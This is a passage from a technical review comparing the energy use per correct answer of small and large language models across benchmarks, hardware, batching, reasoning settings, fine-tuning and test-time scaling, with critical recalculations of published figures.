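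Accuracy and energy per correct answer were only weakly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.12 to 0.37 across the benchmarks. Within every five-point band of AIME accuracy from 40% to 90%, the highest energy per correct answer was 12 to 36 times the lowest. An operator who sets a minimum accuracy can still save a great deal of energy by choosing an efficient model among those that meet it.

The type of question matters about as much. The median energy per correct answer was 0.12 Wh for instruction-following tasks and 5.9 Wh for programming problems.

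### Sizes within one family

The study includes several families with three or more sizes, which is what a test of size needs. In the frontier comparison, however, their sizes are spread over different machines:

| Family | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B | | 122B (10B active), 397B (17B active) |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 12B | 26B (4B active), 31B | |
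| Ministral 3 | 3B | 8B, 14B | |
| Granite 4.2 | 3B, 8B | 30B | |

Only model sizes listed in the same cell were run on the same machine, so comparing Qwen3.5 9B with the 122B, or Granite 8B with the 30B, mixes the effect of size with that of the hardware.

Yang and Armour also plot most individual results without listing the values, and they plan to release the data once a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until then, most energy ratios between neighbouring model sizes are unavailable, including all those for Ministral 3.

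Qwen3.5 4B with reasoning off is on the RTX 5090's frontier, so the 9B can't have matched its score with less energy. The 4B is only narrowly on the frontier, because another developer's 4B model came within 0.1 points of it. The 9B came within five points of the best score on that card, so both sizes may be sensible choices for different needs. Gemma 4 26B is on the RTX PRO 6000's frontier, so the dense 31B must have either used more energy or scored lower.

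In one published comparison of two models from the same developer, Gemma 3 12B used 23 times as much energy as Gemma 4 E2B on the RTX 5090, although the two wrote almost the same number of tokens with reasoning off. The E2B has 5B parameters in total but works like a 2B model, so the 12B is effectively about six times its size. Memory probably explains much of the remaining difference. At 16 bits, the E2B's parameters take up about 10 GB of the card's 32 GB. The 12B's take up 24 GB, which leaves little room for the KV cache and forces small batches.

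The same problem affects the whole design, because each model ran on the smallest machine that could hold it. The largest models on each machine therefore had the least memory left for batching. They would probably use less energy on a machine with more memory, as gpt-oss-120b did when Chung and colleagues ran it on two H100s instead of one.

Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 are also different generations, and newer models score higher at the same size. Yang and Armour compared 30 models with their successors of matching size. With reasoning off, the successors scored 7.6 points higher while using about the same energy. When a new small model beats an old large one, it may do so mostly because it was trained better.

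### Switching reasoning on

The paired tests are the study's cleanest evidence because each changes one thing on the same model and machine. Across 44 pairs, turning reasoning on multiplied energy by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points.

Reasoning rarely lowers the energy used per correct answer, which is energy divided by success rate. At 3.7 times the energy, it does so only if it multiplies the success rate by more than 3.7, which is impossible for a model that already gets more than 27% right. Reasoning did help weaker models more, but outside competition mathematics, the median energy per correct answer was 1.7 to 4.5 times higher for reasoning configurations. The benefit of reasoning is that it answers questions the model would otherwise keep getting wrong.

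The benefit of reasoning differed a lot by developer. Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points and the GLM models 12.0, while the Qwen models lost 0.7. All eight pairs that scored lower with reasoning were Qwen models.

Some of those losses come from the length limit. Each benchmark limited answers to a maximum of between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counted as wrong. Switching reasoning on raised the share of answers that hit the limit from 3% to 17%. For the four Qwen configurations with the biggest losses, the share was 25–62%. If their unfinished answers had been right as often as the finished ones, these four would have scored between 78 and 88. That assumption is generous, since models tend to run out of space on hard questions, and the estimate leaves out the energy needed to finish those answers.

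The researchers then reran four reasoning configurations with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Raising the limit above 32,000 tokens increased scores by 7–25 points on the 2026 AIME and 6–21 points on programming, and multiplied energy use by 1.1 to 6.1. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of the four on AIME to first, so a ranking of reasoning models holds only for the length limit used in the test.

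The last doubling of the limit also shows how unevenly models use extra room:

| Energy per extra point | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (30B, 3B active) | GLM-5.3-Flash (320B, 18B active) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 1 Wh | 239 Wh |
| Programming | 5 Wh | 1,869 Wh |

Tokens near the end of a long answer used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the start. Long texts filled the memory, and the number of answers in progress fell to between a fifth and a third of its starting level, but the processors still drew most of their initial power.

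### Fewer bits and other machines

8-bit storage gave an average saving of 27%, with savings in 27 of the 28 pairs. The median change in score was −0.15 points. The saving was largest on the RTX PRO 6000, at 31%, and smallest on the RTX 5090, at 16%.

Storing weights in 8 bits saves more energy in absolute terms on a large model. It reduced the energy for one pass through all the benchmarks by less than 0.5 kWh for models of 3B to 4B on the RTX 5090, and by 7.8 kWh for Qwen3 235B with reasoning on the H100 server. But it doesn't close the gap between sizes. If a 32B model uses three times as much energy as an 8B model, as in Verma's tests, the 32B model in 8-bit would still use about 2.2 times as much as the 8B model in 16-bit.

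Changing the machine changed every model's energy use by a similar proportion. Two older RTX A6000 cards used about twice as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000, and the GH200 used 0.61 to 0.77 times as much as the RTX PRO 6000. The models' ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between machines. Results from one machine should therefore be a good guide to which models are more efficient on another, as long as both machines run at full load and have enough memory.

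### The same models with one request at a time

When Yang and Armour repeated two benchmarks under light load, with single requests, energy per token rose 6.6-fold on average because speed fell 11-fold while power fell only 1.5-fold.

The increase ranged from 2.9 to 18.5 times, so load can change the energy ratio between two models by a factor of six. With single requests, energy rose with active parameters, from 9.8 joules per token at 12B to 33 for a dense 70B model, or 3.4 times the energy for 5.8 times the active parameters.

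Much of the public discussion relies on tests under these conditions. The best known is AI Energy Score, a rating project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It runs 1,000 queries, one at a time, through each model on H100s, repeats this ten times, and awards one to five stars for GPU energy. It doesn't score the answers, and the developers suggest that users weigh accuracy separately.

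Its AI Energy Score leaderboard, last updated in December 2025, includes several families with more than one size:

| Family | Smaller model, Wh per 1,000 queries | Larger model, Wh per 1,000 queries | Ratio of parameters | Ratio of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 12.3 | 27B: 50.4 | 27 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 | 7B: 16.4 | 13B: 26.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Apertus | 8B: 21.7 | 70B: 697.5 | 8.8 | 32 |
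| Llama 3 | 8B: 17.3 | 70B: 1,719.7 | 8.8 | 99 |

Energy rises more slowly than size as long as both models fit on one GPU, but jumps once the larger model needs several. Size can't explain the leaderboard's 99-fold increase in energy for nine times the parameters, especially when Apertus 70B used less than half as much energy as Llama 3 70B. All the GPUs draw power for a single request, and the software may leave most of them idle while one works. Delavande and colleagues, whose software batched requests as they arrived, found a ratio of 2.5 between the 70B and 8B versions of Llama 3.1. The leaderboard's ratio is therefore a poor measure of the effect of size. If it were accurate, even a 70B model that was always right would use more energy per correct answer than an 8B model that was right 2% of the time.

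Measurements taken one query at a time also overstate the energy a busy service would use. On the leaderboard's reasoning test, gpt-oss-120b at medium effort used 6.6 Wh per query. Yang and Armour tested the same model at the same effort under full load, and it used 1.5 Wh per correct answer to competition mathematics problems.

The project's estimate for reasoning is also much higher. It found that reasoning models used 30 times as much energy per 1,000 prompts as models without reasoning or with it switched off (Fortune, 2025). The ratio of 3.7 from the paired tests is a better estimate for hard questions, where a model writes out a fair amount of working even with reasoning off. For simple prompts the true ratio may well be higher. The leaderboard doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because its reasoning and text-generation tests differ in other ways too. Gemma 3 4B, which has no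 reasoning mode, used 343 times as much energy on the reasoning test as on the text-generation test.

### Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, did measure accuracy, on about a million chat and reasoning queries. They wanted to know how many queries people could move from data centres to their own computers, so they also ran most tests one request at a time. Their main measure is accuracy divided by average power. On Nvidia's B200, it favours the largest of four Qwen3 models:

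| Qwen3 model | Share of queries answered successfully | Accuracy per kilowatt | Average power these figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 49.3% | 1.95 | 253 W |
| 8B | 57.5% | 2.27 | 253 W |
| 14B | 59.5% | 2.35 | 253 W |
| 32B | 69.5% | 2.75 | 253 W |

As the last column shows, accuracy per watt ranks the models only by accuracy, because the processor drew the same power whichever model it ran. A watt is a rate of energy use, so the measure ignores how long a model takes to answer.

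Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which does include time, and the 8B model ranks above the 32B on that measure. The 8B used 3.2 Wh per correct answer and the 32B used 4.7 Wh, because the 32B needed 1.8 times as much energy per query but was right only 1.2 times as often. The researchers say that rankings stay the same across their measures, but the order of these two models reverses.

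A smaller test on the B200 compared single requests with batches of 64. Converted to energy per correct answer, the results are:

| Model | One request at a time | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 Wh | 0.26 Wh |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.8 Wh | 0.34 Wh |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.1 Wh | 0.21 Wh |

The smaller of the two Qwen3 models ranked ahead of the larger in both cases, by a slightly wider margin in the full batch. But gpt-oss-120b moved from last place to first, although the paper again describes the rankings as stable. Of the three models, it has the most total parameters but the fewest active ones, at 5.1B.

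Batching may not always favour mixture-of-experts models. In Verma's tests, Qwen3's 30B mixture-of-experts model used 1.4 times as much energy per token as the dense 8B model with one request and 2.1 times as much at a batch of 64. The models, processors and software differed between the two tests, and neither test is large enough to explain why the results disagree. Even so, a ranking from single requests can't safely be applied to a busy server when one of the models is a mixture of experts.

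Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a service that sends easy queries to small models on Apple desktop computers and the rest to Qwen3 235B in a data centre. Perfect sorting sent 80.7% of queries to the small models and cut energy use by 80.4%. A sorter that was right 80% of the time cut energy use by 64.3%.

Those savings look too large. If the 19.3% of queries that still went to the 235B model used an average amount of energy each, they would account for 19.3% of the original total, leaving about 0.3% for all the queries that the small models answered. Yet the paper's measurements imply about 4.2 Wh per query for Qwen3 8B on the Apple machine. For both figures to hold, the 235B model would have to use around 1,000 Wh per query. The queries that still went to the 235B model could have been unusually short, but hard questions tend to get longer answers.

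## Trials of small models on particular jobs

An operator who needs a model for one job, such as sorting letters or answering exam questions, needs to know whether a small model does that job well enough, not its average over many benchmarks. Tests that measure both quality and energy on a single job mostly favour small models when the answer is a choice from a short list. The results are much less consistent when the model has to write a program or reason through several steps.

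### Choosing from a list

Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026), in *Tug of Watts*, gave medical exam questions to 13 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model ran on one A40, a data-centre card with 48 GB of memory. CodeCarbon, a free program for tracking a computer's energy use, read the card's power sensor and estimated the power of the ordinary processors and memory. The five Qwen3 models show the effect of size within one family:

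| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Energy for all questions | Energy ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 48.7% | 0.022 kWh | 0.045 kWh |
| 1.7B | 54.8% | 0.023 kWh | 0.042 kWh |
| 4B | 68.6% | 0.040 kWh | 0.058 kWh |
| 8B | 67.1% | 0.066 kWh | 0.098 kWh |
| 14B | 74.7% | 0.077 kWh | 0.103 kWh |

The 14B model used 1.9 times as much energy as the 4B but was right only 1.09 times as often. By the break-even rule, the 4B needed an accuracy of 39% (74.7% ÷ 1.925) to match the 14B's energy per right answer, and it scored 69%. Of the two smallest models, the 1.7B used slightly less energy per right answer. It used about 5% more energy than the 0.6B but was right 13% more often.

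Multiple-choice questions overstate what weak models know, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Gemma 3 270M scored 24.9%, no better than guessing, yet its energy per right answer was well below that of Qwen3 14B. One correction is to assume that a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, and to count only the answers it knew. By this estimate, the 4B knew about 58% of the answers and the 14B about 66%. The ratio between them rises to 1.14, still far below 1.9, so the 4B still uses less energy per known answer than the 14B. Its energy per known answer is also now no higher than the 0.6B's.

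The choice of model family affected energy use about as much as halving the model's size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.6% and used 0.038 kWh, slightly less than Qwen3 4B and just over half as much as Qwen3 8B.

Sorting text is another job with a fixed list of answers. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) used a real task from German public administration, sorting public comments about a radioactive waste site into 14 topics. The models sorted 189 comments at a time on H100s. The researchers again measured energy with CodeCarbon and averaged ten runs on different samples. They repeated the test on public collections, including news stories and customer reviews, with 200 texts in each run. The paper labels its Qwen models 2.5, but its links lead to the older Qwen2.

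| Job | Smaller model's accuracy | Larger model's accuracy | Energy ratio | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments, 14 topics | Qwen 7B: 45% | Qwen 72B: 51% | 8.7 | 1.1 |
| Public comments, 14 topics | Llama 3.1 8B: 35% | Llama 3.1 70B: 48% | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Reviews, one to five stars | Qwen 7B: 60% | Qwen 72B: 68% | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| News, 4 topics | Llama 3.1 8B: 71% | Llama 3.1 70B: 88% | 7.9 | 1.2 |
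| News, 4 topics | Qwen 7B: 1% | Qwen 72B: 79% | 8.0 | 79 |

In the first four rows, the small model uses far less energy per right answer than the large one. In the last row, it uses about ten times as much. Qwen 7B's score of 1% on a four-way choice is much worse than guessing, so it probably wrote its answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept. A better prompt might fix that. Still, an operator who had chosen the model for its results on reviews would have discovered the problem only by testing it on news.

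The energy ratios are high partly because the larger models needed two H100s. On an older V100 card, Qwen 7B sorted the comments with 2.6 Wh instead of 5.6 Wh, since a model that writes only a few words makes poor use of a fast processor. Using the V100 would roughly double Qwen 7B's energy advantage over the larger models.

The most accurate method for the public comments was a simple statistical classifier that worked from numerical summaries of each text's meaning. It got 57% right using 0.12 Wh, against 48.7 Wh for Qwen 72B. It had learned from 189 labelled comments, while the language models saw no examples, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of training on the task. The same kind of classifier got 83% right on news, between the scores of the two Llama models, but only 43% on star ratings. For an office with a couple of hundred labelled examples, such a classifier is worth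 trying before any of the models in the table.

### What fine-tuning adds

Sudhi and colleagues fine-tuned all 13 models, meaning they trained each one further on examples of the job. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Energy before | Energy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 48.7% | 49.5% | 0.022 kWh | 0.031 kWh |
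| 4B | 68.6% | 74.2% | 0.040 kWh | 0.054 kWh |
| 8B | 67.1% | 76.9% | 0.066 kWh | 0.064 kWh |
| 14B | 74.7% | 81.0% | 0.077 kWh | 0.089 kWh |

The fine-tuned 4B roughly matched the untuned 14B and used 30% less energy. This is a good reason to fine-tune a small model before buying a bigger processor, but size still mattered after fine-tuning. The 14B also improved, and its lead over the 4B went from 6.2 points to 6.8. The 0.6B gained less than a point.

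Twelve of the 13 models used more energy after fine-tuning, probably because the added parameters ran as separate steps. Merging them into the original parameters would remove most of the increase. The fine-tuned 4B model would then use about half as much energy as the untuned 14B model.

These figures leave out the energy of the fine-tuning itself, which Sudhi and colleagues say operators should spread over the model's working life. Suppose fine-tuning took ten hours on a card drawing 300 watts, or 3 kWh. The fine-tuned 4B model saves 0.023 kWh each time it works through the question set, so it would take about 130 passes to save as much energy as the fine-tuning used. That energy is negligible for a busy service but matters for a job that someone runs once a month.

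Much smaller models can also do well after fine-tuning. In *Emissions and Performance Trade-off Between Small and Large Language Models*, Garg, Gaba and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with at most 250 million parameters for six jobs. They compared these models with untuned versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1 (671B parameters).

| Job | Measure | Best small model | Best large model |
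|---|---|---|---|
| Telling positive reviews from negative | Accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Accuracy | 88% | 80% |
| Describing what code does | Overlap with a reference text | 25.6 | 18.8 |
| Writing short stories | Similarity to a reference text | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning step by step | Final answers right | 47% | 69% |
| Writing Python code | Programs that pass tests | 13% | 66% |

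Garg and colleagues count the first four as comparable. The two classification results are convincing, but the story result isn't, because a good story needn't resemble the reference and nearly all the models scored about 0.8. On the last two jobs, the small models did much worse than the best large one.

Only the small models were fine-tuned, so the table shows the combined effect of size, training and model family. A fine-tuned 7B model might have beaten them all.

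The emissions figures are much less reliable than the accuracy figures. Garg and colleagues report that the small models emitted up to 13,000 times less per query, but they estimated the large models' emissions rather than measuring them. They took a published figure of 4.32 grams for a query to GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and scaled it by active parameters. For Mistral 7B this gives 0.0018 grams per token, or about 12.5 joules on a grid that emits 518 grams per kilowatt-hour. Verma measured 4.7 joules per token for the slightly larger Qwen3-8B with a single request, and 0.10 joules per token with a batch of 64.

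At the lower of Verma's figures, a 400-token program from an 8B model would cause about 0.006 grams of emissions, the same amount that Garg and colleagues report for CodeT5-small. That model has 60 million parameters, and its programs passed 12% of the time, compared with 36% for Mistral 7B. CodeT5-small too would use less energy on a busy processor, so it may well still emit less than the larger models. How much less depends on how each model is served, and a factor of 13,000 is due more to the estimate than to differences between the models.

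### Writing programs and reasoning

A model that writes a database query can fail in more ways than one that picks a category. In Agnihotri, Luthra and Binnig (2026), in *EcoLLM*, 13 models worked on tables of US energy statistics. For the code-writing tasks, a model had to produce a query or short program, which passed only if it had the required format and gave the right result. These were the results for five of the locally run models at the highest of four levels of complexity:

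| Model | Estimated energy per task | Tasks passed | Energy per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.04 Wh | 0% | Undefined |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.05 Wh | 56% | 0.09 Wh |
| Gemma | 0.06 Wh | 0% | Undefined |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10 Wh | 14% | 0.70 Wh |
| CodeLlama | 0.16 Wh | 94% | 0.17 Wh |

DeepSeek-Coder used about a quarter of CodeLlama's energy and produced nothing usable. Qwen2.5 3B had the lowest energy per passed task, but an operator who can't retry would probably prefer CodeLlama.

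The results for the two Qwen models are not good evidence of the effect of size. The 3B passed more than half of the hardest tasks but none of the slightly easier ones, of which the 7B passed 30%. The 3B's failures were probably due to problems with format or with a few particular questions.

The energy figures for local models also need caution, because they are probably much too low. Agnihotri and colleagues estimated them from running time and processor use. Dividing each figure by the running time gives almost exactly 8 watts, so ranking the models by energy is the same as ranking them by speed. The paper describes the hardware in two different ways, and one description includes a pair of V100 graphics cards, which would draw far more than 8 watts. The comparison with OpenAI's hosted models is therefore unreliable, especially since the energy use of those models was estimated by a different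 method.

Agnihotri and colleagues name OpenAI's o3-mini as the most energy-efficient model and note that it failed every code-writing task. It replied in about a quarter of a second, which is hardly long enough for a reasoning model to write a query, so the requests themselves may have failed.

The language of a reasoning problem can substantially change the energy used per right answer. For *Energy-Aware Multilingual Evaluation of Large Language Models*, de Zarzà, Liz and colleagues (2026) translated 79 problems into 13 languages and gave them to five models with 3.8B to 7.3B parameters. The models ran on an H200, a data-centre GPU with more memory than the H100. The researchers measured the GPU's energy use while the models answered one question at a time, in at most 300 tokens.

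Averaged over the five models, a thousand questions took 315 Wh in English, with 51% of the answers right, and 338 Wh in Arabic, with 33% right. Arabic used 7% more energy per question but about 65% more per right answer (1.02 Wh, against 0.62 Wh in English). A small model that is good enough in English may therefore not be good enough in Arabic or Basque. The differences between languages grew as the problems got harder.

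| Model | Parameters | Energy per 1,000 questions | Right answers | Energy per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2B | 157 Wh | 33% | 0.47 Wh |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 251 Wh | 51% | 0.50 Wh |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8B | 272 Wh | 48% | 0.57 Wh |
| Qwen2 7B | 7.1B | 465 Wh | 47% | 0.99 Wh |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7.3B | 461 Wh | 38% | 1.20 Wh |

Phi-4-mini gave more right answers than Qwen2 7B with about half the energy. It is also about half the size, but it comes from a different developer and a later generation, so size is only one possible reason. Mistral 7B used the least energy despite having nearly twice as many parameters as the Phi models, probably because it wrote shorter answers. It also used the least energy per right answer, even though it got two-thirds of the questions wrong. None of these comparisons is between two sizes of model from the same family and generation.

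Everyday office work lies somewhere between sorting and open reasoning. Smaller models such as Gemma 3 and Phi-4 have done most such tasks reliably, including summarising texts, drafting emails and making schedules, although GPT-4o did better overall. Results were better on tasks that combine or rework existing material than on those that call for new concepts. The ratings cover quality, accuracy and ethical responsibility but not energy, so they can help identify tasks to try on a small model but can't show how much energy that would save.

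### Who catches the errors

The same error rate can be tolerable in one job and unacceptable in another. If a model sends a public comment to the wrong department, an official can forward it. Tests can catch a faulty program before anyone uses it. But a wrong answer to a medical question may look right, and checking it takes an expert.

Sudhi and colleagues combine accuracy and energy into a single rating, based on how far a model is from the best possible value of each. Untuned Llama 3.2 3B, which got 61% of the medical questions right, rates as "strong", while fine-tuned Qwen3 14B, which got 81% right, rates as "weak". Choosing the Llama model would avoid about 25 grams of emissions over the whole question set but produce 20 more wrong answers per hundred questions. No hospital should accept that many more errors for such a small saving. Even the Qwen3 model gets almost one question in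 five wrong, so for this job evaluators have to set a minimum accuracy before they compare energy use.

Checking can be a job for a small model. Ngo-Ho, Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Sustainability and Performance*, studied a company's customer-service-style agent, in which one model checks whether another's reply is supported by the material it was given. They ran 1,000 real requests, averaging about 8,000 tokens each, on A100 processors and measured GPU energy with full batches. The quality score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to three labels: supported, unsupported and small talk.

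| Qwen3 model | GPU energy per check | F1 | Time to write the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,177 J | 0.88 | 71 seconds |
| 32B | 2,382 J | 0.92 | 85 seconds |
| 30B mixture-of-experts, 3B active | 456 J | 0.92 | 50 seconds |

The 32B model used twice as much energy as the 14B but scored only 5% higher. The mixture-of-experts model matched the 32B's score with a fifth of the energy, although it is a later version, and the dense models may have spent tokens on reasoning before answering. In the older Qwen2.5 family, the 7B scored 0.74 and the 72B scored 0.75, while the 14B and 32B scored lower than both.

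Those scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which supplied the reference labels, so a model that caught one of GPT-4o's mistakes would lose points. GPT-4o marked only 20 of the 1,000 replies as unsupported. These are the errors the check exists to catch, and so few cases determine a third of the score that a gap of 0.01 is meaningless. The table shows each model at its most energy-efficient setting, but few customers would wait 50 seconds for a check. Smaller batches would be faster but use more energy.

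Whether a small model is worth using for the original reply can depend on how much energy the checker uses. A check by the mixture-of-experts model takes about 0.13 Wh, and one by the dense 32B model about 0.66 Wh. In the earlier example, the small model uses 0.1 Wh, while the large one uses 0.3 Wh and succeeds 90% of the time. The small model's break-even success rate is 30% if checking uses no energy, 48% with the mixture-of-experts checker and 71% with the dense 32B.

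### How often studies report energy and accuracy together

Research on saving energy often leaves out the effect on answers. Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, reviewed 123 studies of energy-saving techniques. For the 63 studies that worked at a single level, they counted how many evaluated accuracy:

| What the technique changes | Studies | Evaluated accuracy |
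|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answer length | 6 | 5 |
| The model | 15 | 12 |
| How the model is served | 26 | 20 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |

That makes 42 of 63, or two-thirds. Leaving out accuracy is defensible for a hardware change that runs the same model with the same arithmetic. Three of those 15 studies left it out for a technique that alters the model, which is much less defensible. The other 60 studies combined several levels, and the review's tables give some entry for accuracy in about 50 of them.

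These counts are generous, because many entries consist only of the word "maintained", which gives no success rate for the break-even rule. The energy data also have gaps. Of the 123 studies, 63 don't name their measurement tool, and only six used an external power meter. Energy per token appears in 24 studies and energy per request in 18. Masthan Ali and colleagues suggest energy per successful task as a better measure for agents, but only as a direction for future work. They also excluded studies that only compare models, so their counts don't measure how often comparisons of large and small models report both energy and accuracy.

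## Whether a small model that reasons longer beats a larger one

A small model can become more accurate without added parameters if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, or if it answers the same question several times and the operator keeps the most common answer. Both methods multiply the number of tokens generated, which can cancel the energy a small model saves per token. A small model trained to reason can still beat a larger one on mathematics, but a larger model that answers directly is usually the better choice for questions that test knowledge.

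### How many extra tokens a small model can afford

If two models are equally accurate, the small one uses less energy per answer as long as

small model's tokens ÷ large model's tokens < large model's energy per token ÷ small model's energy per token

Verma's 32B model used about three times as much energy per token as the 8B, so the 8B could write up to three times as many tokens without using more energy. If the 8B is still less accurate, the limit for equal energy per correct answer shrinks in proportion. With 72% of answers right against 90%, it falls from 3 times as many tokens to 2.4. Abkin and colleagues apply the same rule to one model stored at two precisions, where a 14% energy saving per token offsets at most 16% more tokens.

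Static power barely affects this limit, because the server uses the same energy while waiting with either model, so that energy cancels out. On the quiet server in the earlier example, the small model could still generate four times as many tokens as the large one before it used more energy.

Long answers do change the limit, because each new token requires the processor to read the cache for all the text before it. The energy of an answer of L tokens is roughly

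a × L + b × L² ÷ 2

where a is the energy per token without any earlier text, and b is the extra energy for each earlier token. Chung and colleagues' measurements of Qwen3 32B at a batch of 128 imply about 0.2 joules for a and 0.000032 joules for b. For the 8B model, a would be a third as large, going by Verma's ratio. But b would be more than half as large, because the 8B has 36 layers to the 32B's 64 and each layer stores the same amount per token.

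| Tokens in the 32B model's answer | Tokens the 8B can write for the same energy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,300 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 4,400 | 2.2 |
| 7,000 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| 30,000 | 44,000 | 1.5 |

These estimates are rough because the two measurements behind them came from different tasks. They also assume the same batch size for both models, although the 8B leaves more memory free and could serve more requests at once. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimates that energy per reasoning query, at a median of 5,000 tokens, rises roughly in proportion to the tokens written. By the formula above, attending to earlier text adds about 40% to the 32B's energy at that length, so proportionality is a tolerable approximation, but at 30,000 tokens the addition would be 240%.

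Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Kinetics* and argue that most studies greatly overrate small models that reason at length. They ran Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B on the 2024 AIME, limited answer length, and calculated the work a B200 would do in arithmetic and reading the cache. For the same amount of work, the 14B model was more accurate than the 4B and 8B, even where accuracy was below 40%. Only the 14B and 32B gained from writing more than 10,000 tokens. They conclude that an operator with a model below about 14B should move to a larger one before lengthening its reasoning. For Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, the threshold was 7B.

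The proposed explanation is the size of the cache. Storing 32,000 tokens takes 3.5 GB with Qwen3 0.6B, almost three times as much memory as the model itself. It takes only 8 GB with Qwen3 32B, which has over fifty times as many parameters.

The direction of this result is sound, but the threshold is probably too high for ordinary servers. The calculation leaves out the resources needed to read the parameters, which is reasonable only for batches of thousands of requests. It also has handling earlier text use 10 to 1,000 times the resources of everything else once an answer passes 4,096 tokens. Chung and colleagues could fit only 128 long answers on a B200 at once, and they measured that handling earlier text used a little over half as much energy as everything else at 7,000 tokens.

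### Voting and step-by-step prompts on a 1B model

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, tested whether a 1B-parameter model could match an 8B one. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Llama 3.2 1B and a Llama 8B model on an L40S data-centre GPU. Both models first answered with a single token. The researchers then tried voting with the 1B model, sampling up to 16 answers and taking the most common. They also tried step-by-step prompting, which let the 1B model write up to five steps and 512 tokens.

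The table gives accuracy, with energy as a multiple of the plain 1B's in brackets.

| Subject | Plain 1B | 1B, voting | 1B, step by step | Plain 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 38% | 39% (2.2) | 43% (140) | 56% (1.42) |
| Economics | 40% | 42% (2.8) | 42% (133) | 62% (1.65) |
| Engineering | 37% | 44% (1.7) | 43% (123) | 75% (1.36) |
| Health | 50% | 54% (2.1) | 55% (144) | 78% (1.44) |
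| Humanities | 44% | 46% (2.7) | 45% (134) | 72% (1.63) |
| Mathematics | 11% | 11% (1.9) | 31% (152) | 39% (1.37) |
| Natural sciences | 26% | 27% (2.0) | 29% (156) | 54% (1.41) |
| Sociology | 47% | 48% (2.0) | 60% (133) | 82% (1.40) |

The 8B model was the most accurate in every subject and used less energy than either method of improving the 1B model. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that it offers a better trade-off between energy and accuracy than step-by-step prompting on the 1B. It also used less energy per correct answer than the plain 1B in six subjects, the same amount in humanities and slightly more in economics.

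The energy multiples depend heavily on how the test ran. The card handled one request at a time, which is the least efficient way to write 512 tokens, whereas producing a one-token answer is almost entirely a matter of reading the question. On a busy server, writing a token takes perhaps one to three times as much energy as reading one. For a 150-token question, a 512-token answer would then multiply the energy by about 4 to 10, rather than by 120 or more as in the test. The 8B's multiple would rise towards 8, in line with its size. At full load, the two options could therefore use similar amounts of energy, and the reason to choose the 8B would be its higher accuracy.

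Only the ratios between the paper's energy figures are usable, because the absolute figures seem too high. The paper gives 78,556 kilojoules for the plain 1B model on computer science, enough to run the card at full power for more than 60 hours. The 1B model also scored 11% in mathematics, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement from step-by-step prompting may come from giving answers that the scoring program could read.

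Wilhelm and colleagues suggest using the 1B model without reasoning for humanities, economics and natural sciences, because reasoning helps so little there. That advice is hard to accept for natural sciences, where the 1B model does no better than guessing and the 8B model is twice as accurate for 41% more energy.

Voting helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers all agree. The majority of five answers is then right 68% of the time, using up to five times the energy of a single answer. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%.

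### Models trained to reason

Prompting a 1B model to write out steps is a weak form of reasoning. Developers now train models to reason, with much better results. In *The Energy Cost of Reasoning*, Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025) compared four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5B to 32B, in three forms: the base model, the base model with voting over five answers, and a version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek R1. They measured GPU energy on A100s at a batch size of 16, over twelve sets of questions.

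In mathematics, moving from the 1.5B to the 7B base model added 4.8% accuracy for almost no extra energy. Switching instead to the reasoning version of the 1.5B model added 34.3% for a similar amount of energy. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the 1.5B reasoning model answered 83.2% correctly using 135 Wh, while the 32B base model answered 45.7% correctly using 425 Wh. The small reasoning model used about a sixth as much energy per correct answer.

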